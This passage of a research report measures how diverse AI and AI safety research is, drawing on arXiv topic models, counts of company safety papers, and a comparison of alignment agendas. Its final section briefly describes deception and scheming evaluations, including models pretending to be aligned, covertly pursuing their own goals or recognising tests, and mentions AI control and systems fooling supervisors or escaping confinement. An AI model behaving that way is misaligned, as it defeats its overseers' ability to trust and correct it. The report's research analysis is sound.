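Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million articles then on arXiv. They started with just under 89,000 articles in four categories: artificial intelligence, neural and evolutionary computing, and two machine learning categories. Many AI papers appear in other categories, such as computer vision. To find these, the team took the 20 most distinctive terms from each of the four categories, added terms that occur in similar contexts, and included any article from another category that used these terms often enough.

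They set the threshold for "often enough" by hand. When it was too low, economics papers about agents and preferences got in, which would have made AI look more diverse than it was. The vocabulary may have made AI look less diverse than it was. In three of the four categories it is full of deep learning terms, so the search probably found outside papers on deep learning more easily than papers on other methods.

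The team then sorted the abstracts with the topic model topSBM, which links words that occur in the same abstracts and looks for groups in the resulting network. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance. It found 750 topics, and the team dropped 193 of them. Some of these had only one or two words and were hard to interpret. Others appeared in more than 10% of the papers and mostly consisted of stock academic phrases. Dropping topics this common could also remove a real subject that had come to dominate the field, which a study of narrowing needs to detect.

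### Three metrics, three settings each

| Metric | What it depends on | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | shares | concentration index over all topics; the same index with each paper counted only under its main topic; Shannon entropy |
| Weitzman | distances | cosine, Chebyshev or Jaccard distance |
| Rao-Stirling (D) | shares and distances | cosine distance; correlation distance; cosine distance with each paper counted only under its main topic |

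Shannon entropy, another measure of evenness, rises as the shares become more equal. The distances come from the papers, with two topics counted as close if they often occur in the same articles.

The Weitzman metric is the total length of a tree. A clustering program builds the tree by joining the two closest topics, then the next closest topics or groups, until everything is connected. The tree's length is the sum of the distances at which these joins occur. In the invented field used earlier to illustrate D, the joins in year 1 are at 0.2, 0.7 and 1, for a total of 1.9 (calculated for this report). In year 2, the new interpretability agenda adds another join at 0.2, so the total rises to 2.1. D meanwhile fell, because agent foundations shrank to 2% of the field. The Weitzman metric would stay at 2.1 as long as a single paper on agent foundations remained, and would drop to 1.1 when the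 last one disappeared.

### The trend from 2012 to 2020

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman metric rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. When calculated with Chebyshev distance, it rose again in later years and dropped in 2020. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the drop may only reflect missing data, because their corpus ends in August of that year and a partial year contains fewer topics.

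The content of AI research kept changing while its measured diversity was flat. Topics from computer vision, language processing, and security (including attacks on neural networks) gained share, while topics from the older tradition of symbolic reasoning lost share. A diversity score can therefore stay flat even as one set of topics replaces another.

### More papers can look like more diversity

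Of the AI papers in the collection, 94% appeared after 2012 and 60% after 2018. This matters because a small collection misses some topics and, by chance, over-represents others. If each paper has one topic and the true concentration index is C, the expected index in a random sample of n papers is:

C + (1 − C)/n

The next table applies this to an invented field with 100 equally common topics. All its figures were calculated for this report.

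| Papers in sample | Topics that appear | Apparent effective number | D, as a share of its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 17 | 95% |
| 75 | 53 | 43 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 99.99% |

A growing field can therefore appear to broaden when only the number of papers has changed. D is much less sensitive to the number of papers than the effective number is, since it falls short by only 1/n. The Weitzman metric is very sensitive to it, because every topic the sample misses removes a branch from the tree.

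Klinger and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. They regressed each organisation's diversity on its number of papers, the year, and whether it was a company. In the simplest version, these three variables accounted for 91% to 97% of the variation in the Weitzman metric, but only 32% to 58% of the variation in Rao-Stirling diversity. The number of papers had by far the strongest effect on the Weitzman metric, so that metric mostly measures how much an organisation publishes.

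### Three robustness tests

Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis in three ways. Each time they ran twenty topic models, with the number of topics drawn at random between 200 and 400.

- **A different definition of AI.** They added papers linked by citations to a sample of 10,000 papers in their collection. This checks whether the result depends on their vocabulary search.
- **A different topic model.** They sorted 50,000 of their papers with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older and more common method than topSBM.
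- **Equal years.** They drew 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020 and sorted those with LDA.

The third test is the most important. It removes the direct effect of growth in the number of papers. It also addresses the problem that a topic model trained mostly on recent papers will divide recent research more finely than older research, making later years look more diverse.

In all three tests, diversity generally rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated, with a decline in some cases. Some versions of the Weitzman metric again behaved differently. The rise and plateau therefore do not seem to be artefacts of corpus size or of one topic model. However, the tests don't address every choice, since all three rely on arXiv and the second and third start from the same selection of AI papers.

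### Are companies narrower?

Klinger and colleagues compared companies with everyone else by repeatedly sampling 1,000 papers from 2015 onwards that involved a company and 1,000 that did not. The company papers were less diverse on all three metrics and in all nine settings. They had relatively more work on recommendation systems, advertising, computer hardware and adversarial attacks, and less on health, law and ethics.

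This shows a real difference between the two groups of papers, but it doesn't show that companies made the field narrower. About 60% of the company papers also had an author from an educational institution. And a specialised group can add to a field's diversity if its topics are far enough from everyone else's.

The regressions give weaker evidence. They cover 2018 to 2020 and include 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers. A negative coefficient means companies' research was less diverse than that of other organisations with similar output. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the conventional 5% level, and values beyond about ±1.65 at the 10% level.

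| Metric and setting | Company coefficient (t-value) | With a separate effect for each organisation (t-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, all topics | −0.07 (−0.99) | −0.30 (−0.80) |
| Balance, main topic | −0.13 (−1.79) | −0.43 (−1.33) |
| Balance, entropy | −0.08 (−1.67) | −0.45 (−2.25) |
| Weitzman, cosine | 0.04 (0.69) | 0.09 (0.89) |
| Weitzman, Chebyshev | −0.01 (−0.15) | 0.04 (0.43) |
| Weitzman, Jaccard | −0.10 (−4.41) | −0.23 (−2.84) |
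| Rao-Stirling, cosine | −0.09 (−1.28) | −0.26 (−0.69) |
| Rao-Stirling, correlation | −0.02 (−0.32) | −0.12 (−0.28) |
| Rao-Stirling, main topic | −0.31 (−3.66) | −0.72 (−2.22) |

Klinger and colleagues put at least one star beside each of their 18 coefficients, and their key defines one star as significant at the 10% level. But by the t-values, only seven coefficients are significant at that level, and only five at the 5% level. The single stars are evidently a mistake. One marks a coefficient with a t-value of −0.15, which is far from significant.

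They also write that the company effect "gains strength and significance" when they add a separate effect for each organisation. The coefficients for balance and Rao-Stirling diversity do get larger, but the t-values move closer to zero in five of the six cases. The right-hand column is also hard to interpret. An organisation that is a company in 2018 is still a company in 2020, so its separate effect already includes the effect of being a company, and the two can't be estimated separately without a further assumption.

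Company status therefore has a mostly negative but often weak association with diversity. The evidence for an association with output is much stronger. Organisations that publish more are more diverse in every regression, with t-values from about 7 to 67. Part of this association comes from the sampling effect described above, and part is probably real, since an organisation with more researchers can cover more topics.

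After adjusting for output, the narrowest organisations included universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as companies (Google and Microsoft), so the contrast is not simply between the two groups. The estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain, however.

### Stagnation and narrowing

Klinger and colleagues conclude that their findings are "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing of AI research". The evidence better supports the weaker claim that AI research stopped broadening around 2017. The field was still more diverse at the end of the period than in 2012 by the study's balance and Rao-Stirling metrics.

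The size of these changes is also unclear, because the team rescaled each series by its own average and spread to show different metrics on one chart. This preserves the shape of each curve, but a small change can look the same as a large one.

Some of Klinger and colleagues' evidence does point to an actual decline. Diversity fell in some of the robustness tests, and topics seem to have moved closer together. In a network that links topics occurring in the same papers, the average number of steps between topics fell from 5.8 in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020. However, the later period had many more papers, which create more links and so shorten the paths even if research has not changed. Topics also move closer when researchers combine them in new ways. Klinger and colleagues value diversity partly because it permits such combinations, yet these combinations reduce disparity when distance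 is based on shared papers.

The data can't show whether the plateau is a bad sign, because that would require an estimate of how diverse the field would otherwise have been. A field that attracts so many new people might be expected to explore more widely, so a flat score could mean that most of them joined the dominant approach. Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field.

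### Later studies of AI research

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal their shares are. Inequality fell until around 2012 and then rose. The paper suggests that deep learning may have overshadowed other topics, and calls this consistent with an earlier finding that AI research had narrowed.

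However, the dates do not match Klinger and colleagues' results. In their data, balance improved for about five years after 2012, but in the newer study's data, topics became less equal over the same period. The two studies use different topic models and different measures of inequality, which may explain the conflict. Until someone applies both methods to the same papers, the newer result does little to confirm the older one.

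Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the period to 2024 in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences in five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web and information retrieval. On a map based on the papers' text, the subfields were mostly separate in 2000–2009 and had merged around a dense core by 2020–2024. The subfields may have converged on shared methods, but the later maps also include many more papers, which would fill gaps between groups even without convergence.

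Li and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the academic disciplines that each paper draws on and of those that later cite it. Both stayed about the same over time. These figures measure the breadth of individual papers, not of the field. If every paper drew on the same five disciplines, each would look broad even as the field became uniform. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the plateau.

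Its figures on industry show why one average for all companies can mislead. In 2020–2024, only 11% of the machine learning papers had an author from industry, compared with 40% to 60% of web and information retrieval papers throughout the period.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures diversity by the average Jensen-Shannon distance between papers, not by their topics. The distance between two papers is zero when they use the same words in the same proportions, so more standard wording can look like a loss of ideas. Diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics after 2022, while the paper describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI. In health and life sciences, diversity seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but much of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 boilerplate phrases.

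### Whether AI tools narrow other sciences

Separately, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined whether scientists who use AI study a narrower range of subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. The team used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

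They turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers and measured the "knowledge extent" of a group of papers:

KE = maxᵢ ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the group. Knowledge extent is therefore the distance from c to the farthest paper. Because larger groups are more likely to include a distant paper, Hao and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers, repeating the comparison 1,000 times in each discipline. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

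A single outlier determines each sample's knowledge extent, so a sample with 999 papers on the same problem and one far away would have a large extent. Like the Weitzman metric, knowledge extent ignores how effort is distributed. However, a separate entropy measure that does reflect the distribution was also lower for AI papers. The main result also held with cosine distance, fewer dimensions, a second database of 23.6 million papers, or only papers published since 2023.

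*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reaches a similar result using topics instead of distances. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among other works.

Both comparisons are between papers that use AI and papers that don't, so neither shows that science as a whole has narrowed. A small specialised group can be narrower than the rest without narrowing the whole. Papers with a common method also share vocabulary, which brings their embeddings closer. A fairer test would compare papers that use AI with papers that use another single technique, such as X-ray crystallography. Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but later acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

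Their explanation resembles Wentworth's streetlight argument, and they also warn of research "under the lamp post". They found more AI use in topics whose papers mention data more often, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before deep learning to 0.43 since 2023. Funding priorities and earlier citation rates had almost no correlation with AI use. A similar test of whether alignment researchers go where experiments are easy to run could compare the growth of each agenda with the availability of models, benchmarks and code for it.

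### What an alignment version would need

An alignment version of Klinger and colleagues' study would first need a corpus that uses the same inclusion rule for every year. The rule should not depend on the vocabulary of the currently dominant agendas. The study would also need separate results for forum posts and papers, as well as combined results, because so much theoretical work appears only on forums.

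Researchers would then train one topic model on an equal number of texts from each year and use it to sort the texts from all years. With only a few hundred texts a year, 750 topics would be far too many. Researchers should remove boilerplate, but check frequent topics by hand before dropping them.

The yearly samples should be equal in size, and no larger than the smallest year allows. The shallow reviews had about 200 links in 2023 and 800 in 2025. If the true effective number of agendas had stayed at 42, a sample of 200 would give an estimate of about 35 and a sample of 800 about 40 (calculated for this report), so an unchanged field would seem to broaden. Alternatively, the concentration index can be estimated as the share of pairs of different papers that have the same topic. This estimate is accurate on average at any sample size.

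Researchers would need more than one metric. The number of topics measures variety, the effective number also accounts for balance, and D or the similarity-adjusted effective number also accounts for disparity. Researchers should report each in its own units so that readers can see how large a change is. They could also calculate D twice, once with the distances fixed for all years and once with distances recalculated every year. If only the second version fell, the topics would have moved closer together without any shift of effort between them.

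The results should also include the number of papers on each topic. If the effective number of topics fell while every topic gained papers, alignment research would have become more concentrated without abandoning any topic.

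## Safety papers from the leading AI companies

Klinger and colleagues found that companies publish a narrower range of AI research than other organisations do. Two teams have counted safety papers from the largest AI companies. One count stops in July 2024 and the other in March 2025, so both describe an earlier state of the field.

### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It includes only research on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, so it counts papers on making a model forget dangerous biology but not papers on making it forget a person's private data.

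The team searched arXiv for titles with certain keywords and collected papers that the companies linked on their own websites. They included only papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suggest a category for each paper, then reviewed the suggestions.

| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | train models on people's judgements, or help people judge better | 31 |
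| Mechanistic interpretability | work out what a model computes internally | 19 |
| Robustness | keep models reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | measure and reduce a model's drive for power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | stop models from deceiving people | 3 |
| Safety by design | find safer alternatives to deep learning | 2 |
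| Unlearning | remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms | build misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | prevent harm from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | get safe work out of models that may be hostile | 0 |

Subtracting the other categories from the 80 papers leaves 31 on human feedback. The effective number of approaches is 4.2 (this and the other effective numbers in this section were calculated for this report). The two largest categories contain 62% of the papers. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations, contains 2.5%.

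The human feedback category is very broad. It includes the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings as well as debate, which the team calls much more speculative. Splitting the category in half would raise the effective number from 4.2 to 6.1.

Interpretability ranks second mostly because of Anthropic, which published 12 of the papers by the team's count. The team suggests that Anthropic's own history and values may explain this better than any incentive that all the companies share. They give the category's total as 19 in one place and 17 in another, so the other two companies together published either seven or five.

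### What the search missed

In *IAPS*, a LessWrong post about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy estimates that the search missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. He lists three papers and two blog posts, plus two more papers that would count if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback was.

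Adding all seven would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30% but lower the effective number only to 4.1. The comparison between companies would change much more, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI together would have 12 to 14 interpretability papers, at least as many as Anthropic.

Delaney replied that most of the papers had no matching keyword and no link on the company's website. He declined to add them because adding papers for only one company would be inconsistent. He also said the study let each company decide what counts as a paper. It therefore included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", which Anthropic's website lists as papers, though Conmy considered Google DeepMind's missing blog posts to be of comparable standard.

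Conmy also noticed that GPT-4o had classified a paper on discovering agents under interpretability. Delaney answered that the team had moved it to safety by design. The correction increased that category from one paper to two.

### Two versions of the same count

The first version of the study included 61 company papers in eight approaches and none in three others. IAPS then discovered that a coding issue had excluded some relevant papers, and finalised a corrected version in September 2024. The corrected version includes 80 papers in nine approaches and none in the other two, so the error had made one approach look absent from the companies' research.

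Without the first version's category counts, we can't calculate its effective number exactly. If the correction only added papers and left the old ones in their categories, the number was between 2.7 and 5.2, so the error could have changed the measured diversity a great deal or hardly at all. If the 19 missing papers were a random selection, the number was about 4.1.

The corrected figure is also uncertain because the sample is small. If we treat the 80 papers as random draws from a longer stream of company research, the 95% range for the effective number is about 3.4 to 5.5. A year-on-year change from 4.2 to 5 would be well within that range.

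A count of zero is even less informative, because an approach that makes up 3% of the companies' research would still have about a 9% chance of not appearing among 80 papers. The team says the zero for multi-agent safety understates the work. Google DeepMind had published relevant research, including the Melting Pot tests of how AI agents cooperate, but the search rules excluded it. The company also had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems, which did not describe its work as safety.

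The count of zero papers on control no longer reflects the wider field, though it may still reflect the companies' work. By 2025, control was one of the largest agendas in Arb Research's shallow review.

### Why companies might favour some approaches

IAPS also considered companies' incentives to pursue each approach, partly because companies may not publish all their work. It looked at reputation, regulation, and how much the research would improve the usefulness of a company's products.

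Human feedback makes chatbots far more helpful. The team expected companies to put most of their effort into methods that already work, such as training on ratings, and less into ideas like debate that need years of research. Safety evaluations help a company persuade regulators and customers that its systems are safe, but the desire to persuade them may also lead companies to design tests that are too easy to pass. The team therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to support evaluations regardless of how much companies do.

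Some approaches could hurt the company that pursues them. A model organism that deceives its users might alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If the company's product later causes harm, the research could also be evidence in court that the company knew of the danger. Reducing power-seeking could make AI agents less valuable, because the persistent planning that makes them useful also raises concerns about power-seeking.

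In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear which company is to blame when several companies' systems interact badly. Safety by design may produce systems that are less capable than ordinary ones, at least at first.

The team concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design may progress slowly without outside support. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post asked why control was not on the list, since it had no company papers and companies seemed to have little incentive to work on it. The commenter also questioned the reasoning about model organisms, arguing that if researchers tried to build misaligned models and found it difficult, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than feared and would weaken the case for regulation.

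Incentives could also explain either more or less work on other approaches. The team suggests that a company might avoid interpretability because better tools could bring stricter rules, or pursue it because a lead would help under those rules. The team's reasons for the distribution of papers are plausible, but it could have found reasons for a different distribution.

### Companies and universities compared

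Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much broader definition of safety in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a working paper from the Social Science Research Council. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities.

A keyword search cut the collection roughly in half, and a language model then selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Of these, 383 came from companies and 795 from universities. When credit for each paper is split among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability papers make up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and about an eighth of the universities' (calculated for this report).

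A language model also placed each safety paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, including making models helpful as well as harmless
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- policy and governance
- risks after deployment, such as addictive or manipulative products

Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models in describing this sorting, so it is unclear which one did it.

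Strauss and colleagues report that company research concentrates on testing and alignment, and that work on both has accelerated. The companies give little attention to policy, risks after deployment and agentic safety, and ethics and bias are much more prominent in university research. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to a concern with existential risk, which focuses attention on the model itself rather than on how people use it.

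Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the 2024 study's findings, but the confirmation is not independent because they reused its collection of Anthropic and OpenAI papers. Testing is one of the two leading categories in their study but accounts for only 9 of the 80 papers in the earlier one. Much of this gap probably comes from definitions, since Strauss and colleagues count ordinary performance benchmarks as testing, while the earlier study includes only tests for dangerous properties.

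The evidence that company research neglects the real-world use of AI is weaker than the headline suggests. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, which made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The share of papers on hallucinations and coding errors was about twice as large for companies as for universities (calculated for this report). The researchers also asked two language models what share of the testing papers dealt substantively with systems in use. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35% and differed little between companies and universities.

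### Concentration of influence

Strauss and colleagues also call AI governance research "highly concentrated" in a few companies. They base this mainly on citations and do not calculate a concentration index for topics or organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. For generative AI as a whole, Google DeepMind has more citations than the top four universities combined.

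Their totals for generative AI make it possible to calculate how concentrated the eleven organisations are.

| | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 |
| **Effective number of organisations** | **7.6** | **5.9** |

Citations are more concentrated than papers, but both figures are fairly high for a list of eleven, and both exclude organisations outside that list. Concentration among organisations is also separate from concentration among agendas, since forty small groups could all pursue the same agenda.

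Citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seems to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total of 17,709 by 73% (calculated for this report), but its paper count by only one.

### The 2025 listings

The 2025 shallow review lists 54 outputs under AI companies: 21 for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Google DeepMind published the most safety papers in Strauss and colleagues' count, but in the shallow review Anthropic has 50% more outputs than Google DeepMind. The difference may come from the sources. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind and relied on a database that contained no Anthropic papers, so they had to add those from the company's website. The shallow review also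 includes posts and reflects its team's judgement of what matters.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 48 outputs between them for a single year, compared with 80 papers over 31 months in the 2024 study, or about 31 a year. The two counts follow different rules, so they don't show that the companies' output grew by half. The company totals also don't show whether their research became more or less diverse. Someone could test that by sorting the 54 outputs into the 2024 study's eleven approaches and checking whether control and multi-agent safety still have no work in them.

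*i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes a more recent database of nearly 4,000 safety papers, which a LessWrong user had Anthropic's model Claude collect and summarise. The database is too broad to settle the question because it doesn't break the papers down by company. The search started with about 350 papers and found the rest by following citations, so the database under-represents blog posts and papers that aren't on arXiv. Commenters pointed out that it missed some of the interpretability work that Anthropic's researchers publish on their own site.

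Judging by the database, the eighty company papers are a small part of a literature of thousands, even allowing for the shorter period they cover and the author's view that most of that literature is not substantive. A change in what the three companies publish would hardly alter a count of all safety papers, but it could reflect a large change in what people in the field are doing.

### Research that companies do not publish

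Companies have several reasons to keep safety research private. A paper on defending a model may help people attack it, so IAPS suspected that companies do more robustness research than they publish. Competition is another reason. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's generative AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was slowing research releases to protect its lead. But publications also fell at several universities, which have no commercial lead to protect, so part of the drop may be an artifact of the database.

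Other safety work never becomes a paper because its purpose is to change what the company does. Google DeepMind (2024) says its Frontier Safety team's mission is to anticipate and evaluate dangerous capabilities and help Google prepare for them. A count of papers could include the team's published evaluations but not Google's internal preparations.

The largest gap is probably in iterative alignment, where Arb Research's staff estimate is far out of proportion to the outputs it lists. Strauss and colleagues divide credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, but this doesn't correct for the gap, because a paper written entirely by OpenAI employees adds one to OpenAI's total no matter how many of them wrote it.

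The effect on measured diversity depends on which research is missing. The table recalculates the 2024 study's effective number under three invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Companies published everything | 4.2 |
| They published half of their robustness work and everything else | 4.4 |
| They published a quarter of their human feedback work and everything else | 1.9 |

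In the last case, the companies' real research would be less than half as diverse as their publications suggest. Secrecy about smaller approaches would have the opposite effect, but a weaker one.

Changes in publication policy can also look like changes in research. If the three companies had stopped publishing on robustness but continued the work, the effective number would have fallen from 4.2 to 3.4. To tell the two apart, an outside researcher would need a record of effort that does not depend on publication, such as the number of staff on each safety team each year. Companies could release those numbers without revealing any results.

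## When two agendas count as different

In its notes on method, Arb Research offers three answers to what makes something an agenda: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and ...". Two bodies of work can be similar in one of these ways but not the others, so anyone who lists agendas or assigns distances between them has to decide which kind of similarity matters.

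### Four tests

Arb Research's answers suggest three tests of whether two agendas differ. The case for diversity as a hedge suggests a fourth.

- **Method.** Do the researchers do the same kind of thing to the same material?
- **Problem.** Would success in either agenda solve the same problem?
- **People and training.** Do the same people do the work, or people who learned it from the same teachers?
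- **Assumptions.** Which claims about AI must be true for the work to help, and do both agendas rely on them?

The right test depends on why one wants diversity. Someone who wants a stock of techniques for later researchers to combine should compare methods, while someone looking for neglected problems should compare problems. Someone concerned about lock-in should compare the people involved, since researchers who trained together tend to share habits and blind spots. Someone who wants a hedge should mainly compare assumptions, because two agendas that rely on the same false claim will both fail, even if they differ in other ways.

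The 2025 review records something relevant to each test. Many entries have a list of names and a "theory of change", which explains how the work is supposed to help. Many also have a "general approach" (engineering, behavioural or cognitive) and a "target case", which is the difficulty of the alignment problem the work is meant for (average, pessimistic or worst-case). These last two allow only nine combinations for 74 agendas, so very different agendas often share both labels. For example, Arb Research classes data filtering, safeguards and monitoring a model's written reasoning all as engineering for the average case.

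The problem labels are also coarse. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* counts the agendas under each of Dalrymple's 13 problems, for a total of 128 labels. Three problems have 62% of the labels: goals that generalise wrongly to new situations (29 agendas), superintelligent systems that fool their supervisors (26), and human values that are hard to specify (24). The effective number of problems is 6.6. (These totals and all other calculations in this section are this report's own.) Two agendas may share a label only because the label is common. The page also presents the list as one view of the field, so a critic of that view might divide the problems differently.

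The lists of names are the weakest of these data. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists ten people and three outputs under *Pragmatic interpretability*, but only three of those people wrote any of the outputs.

### Inoculation prompting and steering

Inoculation prompting changes a model's training by having it misbehave mildly on request. Steering adjusts the model's internal signals, or the probabilities of its next words, while it is running, without changing its training. These are clearly different agendas when classified by method.

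Two agendas in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Inoculation prompting* and *Inference-time* steering, are identical by their stated assumptions. Their pages list the same eleven assumptions in the same words, along with the same general approach (engineering) and target case (average). The assumptions the agendas supposedly share include that models learn roughly human concepts, that deceiving people without practice is hard, and that training a model towards wanted behaviour also leads it away from unwanted behaviour. Fabien Roger is also an author of one output in each agenda.

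The match may be partly due to layout. In Arb Research's post, the list appears only once, as the general theory of change for iterative alignment, and the website seems to have copied it to the entries that follow. Each agenda also depends on something not on the list. Inoculation prompting works only if a model that misbehaves on request in training behaves well when not asked to misbehave. Steering works only if the adjustment has the same effect on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones.

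The opposite happens with activation engineering. Like steering, it edits the internal signals of a running model, but Arb Research files it under white-box safety, far from steering, and gives it a different rationale, which is to test theories about what happens inside models and to add one more layer of defence. The two agendas therefore have different stated assumptions despite using almost the same method, probably because they are listed under different headings.

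Matching attributes can also hide a disagreement. Safeguards have the same general approach and target case as steering. But the first item in steering's list is the assumption that language models don't seem very dangerous, whereas Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* describes building defences on top of an unsafe model. If models turn out to be dangerous, the case for steering gets weaker and the case for safeguards gets stronger, so someone who wants a hedge should count the two as far apart.

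### Sparse coding and reverse engineering

Sparse coding and reverse engineering both try to explain what a trained network computes. Sparse coding studies activations, the network's internal activity. Arb Research divides the outputs of reverse engineering into work on activations and work on weights, the fixed numbers a network learns in training, so only part of reverse engineering studies the same thing as sparse coding. Several papers listed under sparse coding also use sparse features to find circuits, which is a reverse engineering task, so the boundary between the two agendas is unclear.

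Reverse engineering and sparse coding have similar problem labels. They share two, and sparse coding has one more, the difficulty of specifying values. They look like separate communities from their lists of names, since only Leo Gao is on both, but at least seven researchers, including Nora Belrose, Max Tegmark and Atticus Geiger, wrote or co-wrote outputs in both agendas. If asked where one agenda ends, these researchers might well say they had never thought about it.

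Sparse coding targets the average case, while reverse engineering targets the worst case. If models hide their intentions from the start, the partial list of features from sparse coding may be of little use, but a full account of the mechanism from reverse engineering might still expose those intentions. The two agendas also share a large risk, because both need networks to break down into parts that people can understand and dangerous reasoning to be visible in those parts.

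Pragmatic interpretability differs from reverse engineering mainly in its aims. Its researchers use lightweight tools on immediate safety problems and have given up on explaining the model completely. Arb Research lists one post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, both as an output of this agenda and as a critique of reverse engineering. A comparison of techniques might rate the two agendas as similar, even though pragmatic interpretability exists partly because its researchers stopped believing in reverse engineering.

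### Deception evals and scheming evals

Deception evals are meant to show that models can learn and carry out deceptive behaviour, such as pretending to be aligned. Scheming evals test for a strategic kind of deception in which a model covertly pursues a long-term goal of its own. Arb Research defines scheming as a form of deception, which makes scheming evals a special case of deception evals. Researchers in both agendas put a model in situations where deception would benefit it and observe what it does.

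The two agendas differ in what would count as a finding. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Oxford researcher Harry Mayne argues that "scheming requires intent" and that the model has to act of its own volition. An experimenter who instructs a model to deceive and then catches it doing so has shown that it can deceive, but by Mayne's standard has not found scheming. Scheming evals must therefore also assume that a tester can tell a model's own plan from role-play or obedience.

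Both agendas depend on models behaving in tests as they would in real use, and on artificial scenarios being informative about real ones. If models learn to recognise tests, the results of both agendas could become misleading at the same time.

### Unlearning and data filtering

Unlearning and data filtering have the same goal but different methods. Data filtering removes dangerous material, such as instructions useful for making weapons, before a model trains on it. Most unlearning research is meant to remove dangerous knowledge after training, though a few studies change the original training instead.

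Arb Research's problem labels for unlearning and data filtering do not overlap. It puts unlearning under three problems: systems that hack the software supervising them, systems that escape confinement, and humanlike minds that are not necessarily safe. It puts data filtering under goals that generalise wrongly and values that are hard to specify. A program that calculated distance from these labels would give the pair the maximum of 1, although both agendas aim to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. The labels describe how each agenda might bear on a theory of superintelligence but leave out what the researchers are trying to do.

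Unlearning and training data filtering could fail separately or together. If unlearning only hides knowledge, so that a little further training brings it back, filtering might still work. If filters miss dangerous documents, unlearning might still remove what the model learned from them. But neither helps much if a capable model can work out the missing knowledge or look it up.

### How the ranking changes

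Each test needs a scoring rule to turn these comparisons into distances. The method rule used here has three questions: whether two agendas act at the same stage of a model's life, whether they act on the same material, and whether they have the same purpose (changing, explaining or testing the model). Each "no" adds a third to the distance, and each "partly" adds a sixth. Under the assumption rule, the distance is the number of assumptions that only one of the two agendas needs, divided by the number that at least one needs. The assumptions are the eleven on the website for inoculation prompting and steering, and the ones described above for the other pairs.

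| Pair | Distance by method | Distance by assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Deception evals and scheming evals | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sparse coding and reverse engineering | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Inoculation prompting and steering | 0.67 | 0 |
| Unlearning and data filtering | 0.67 | 0.50 |

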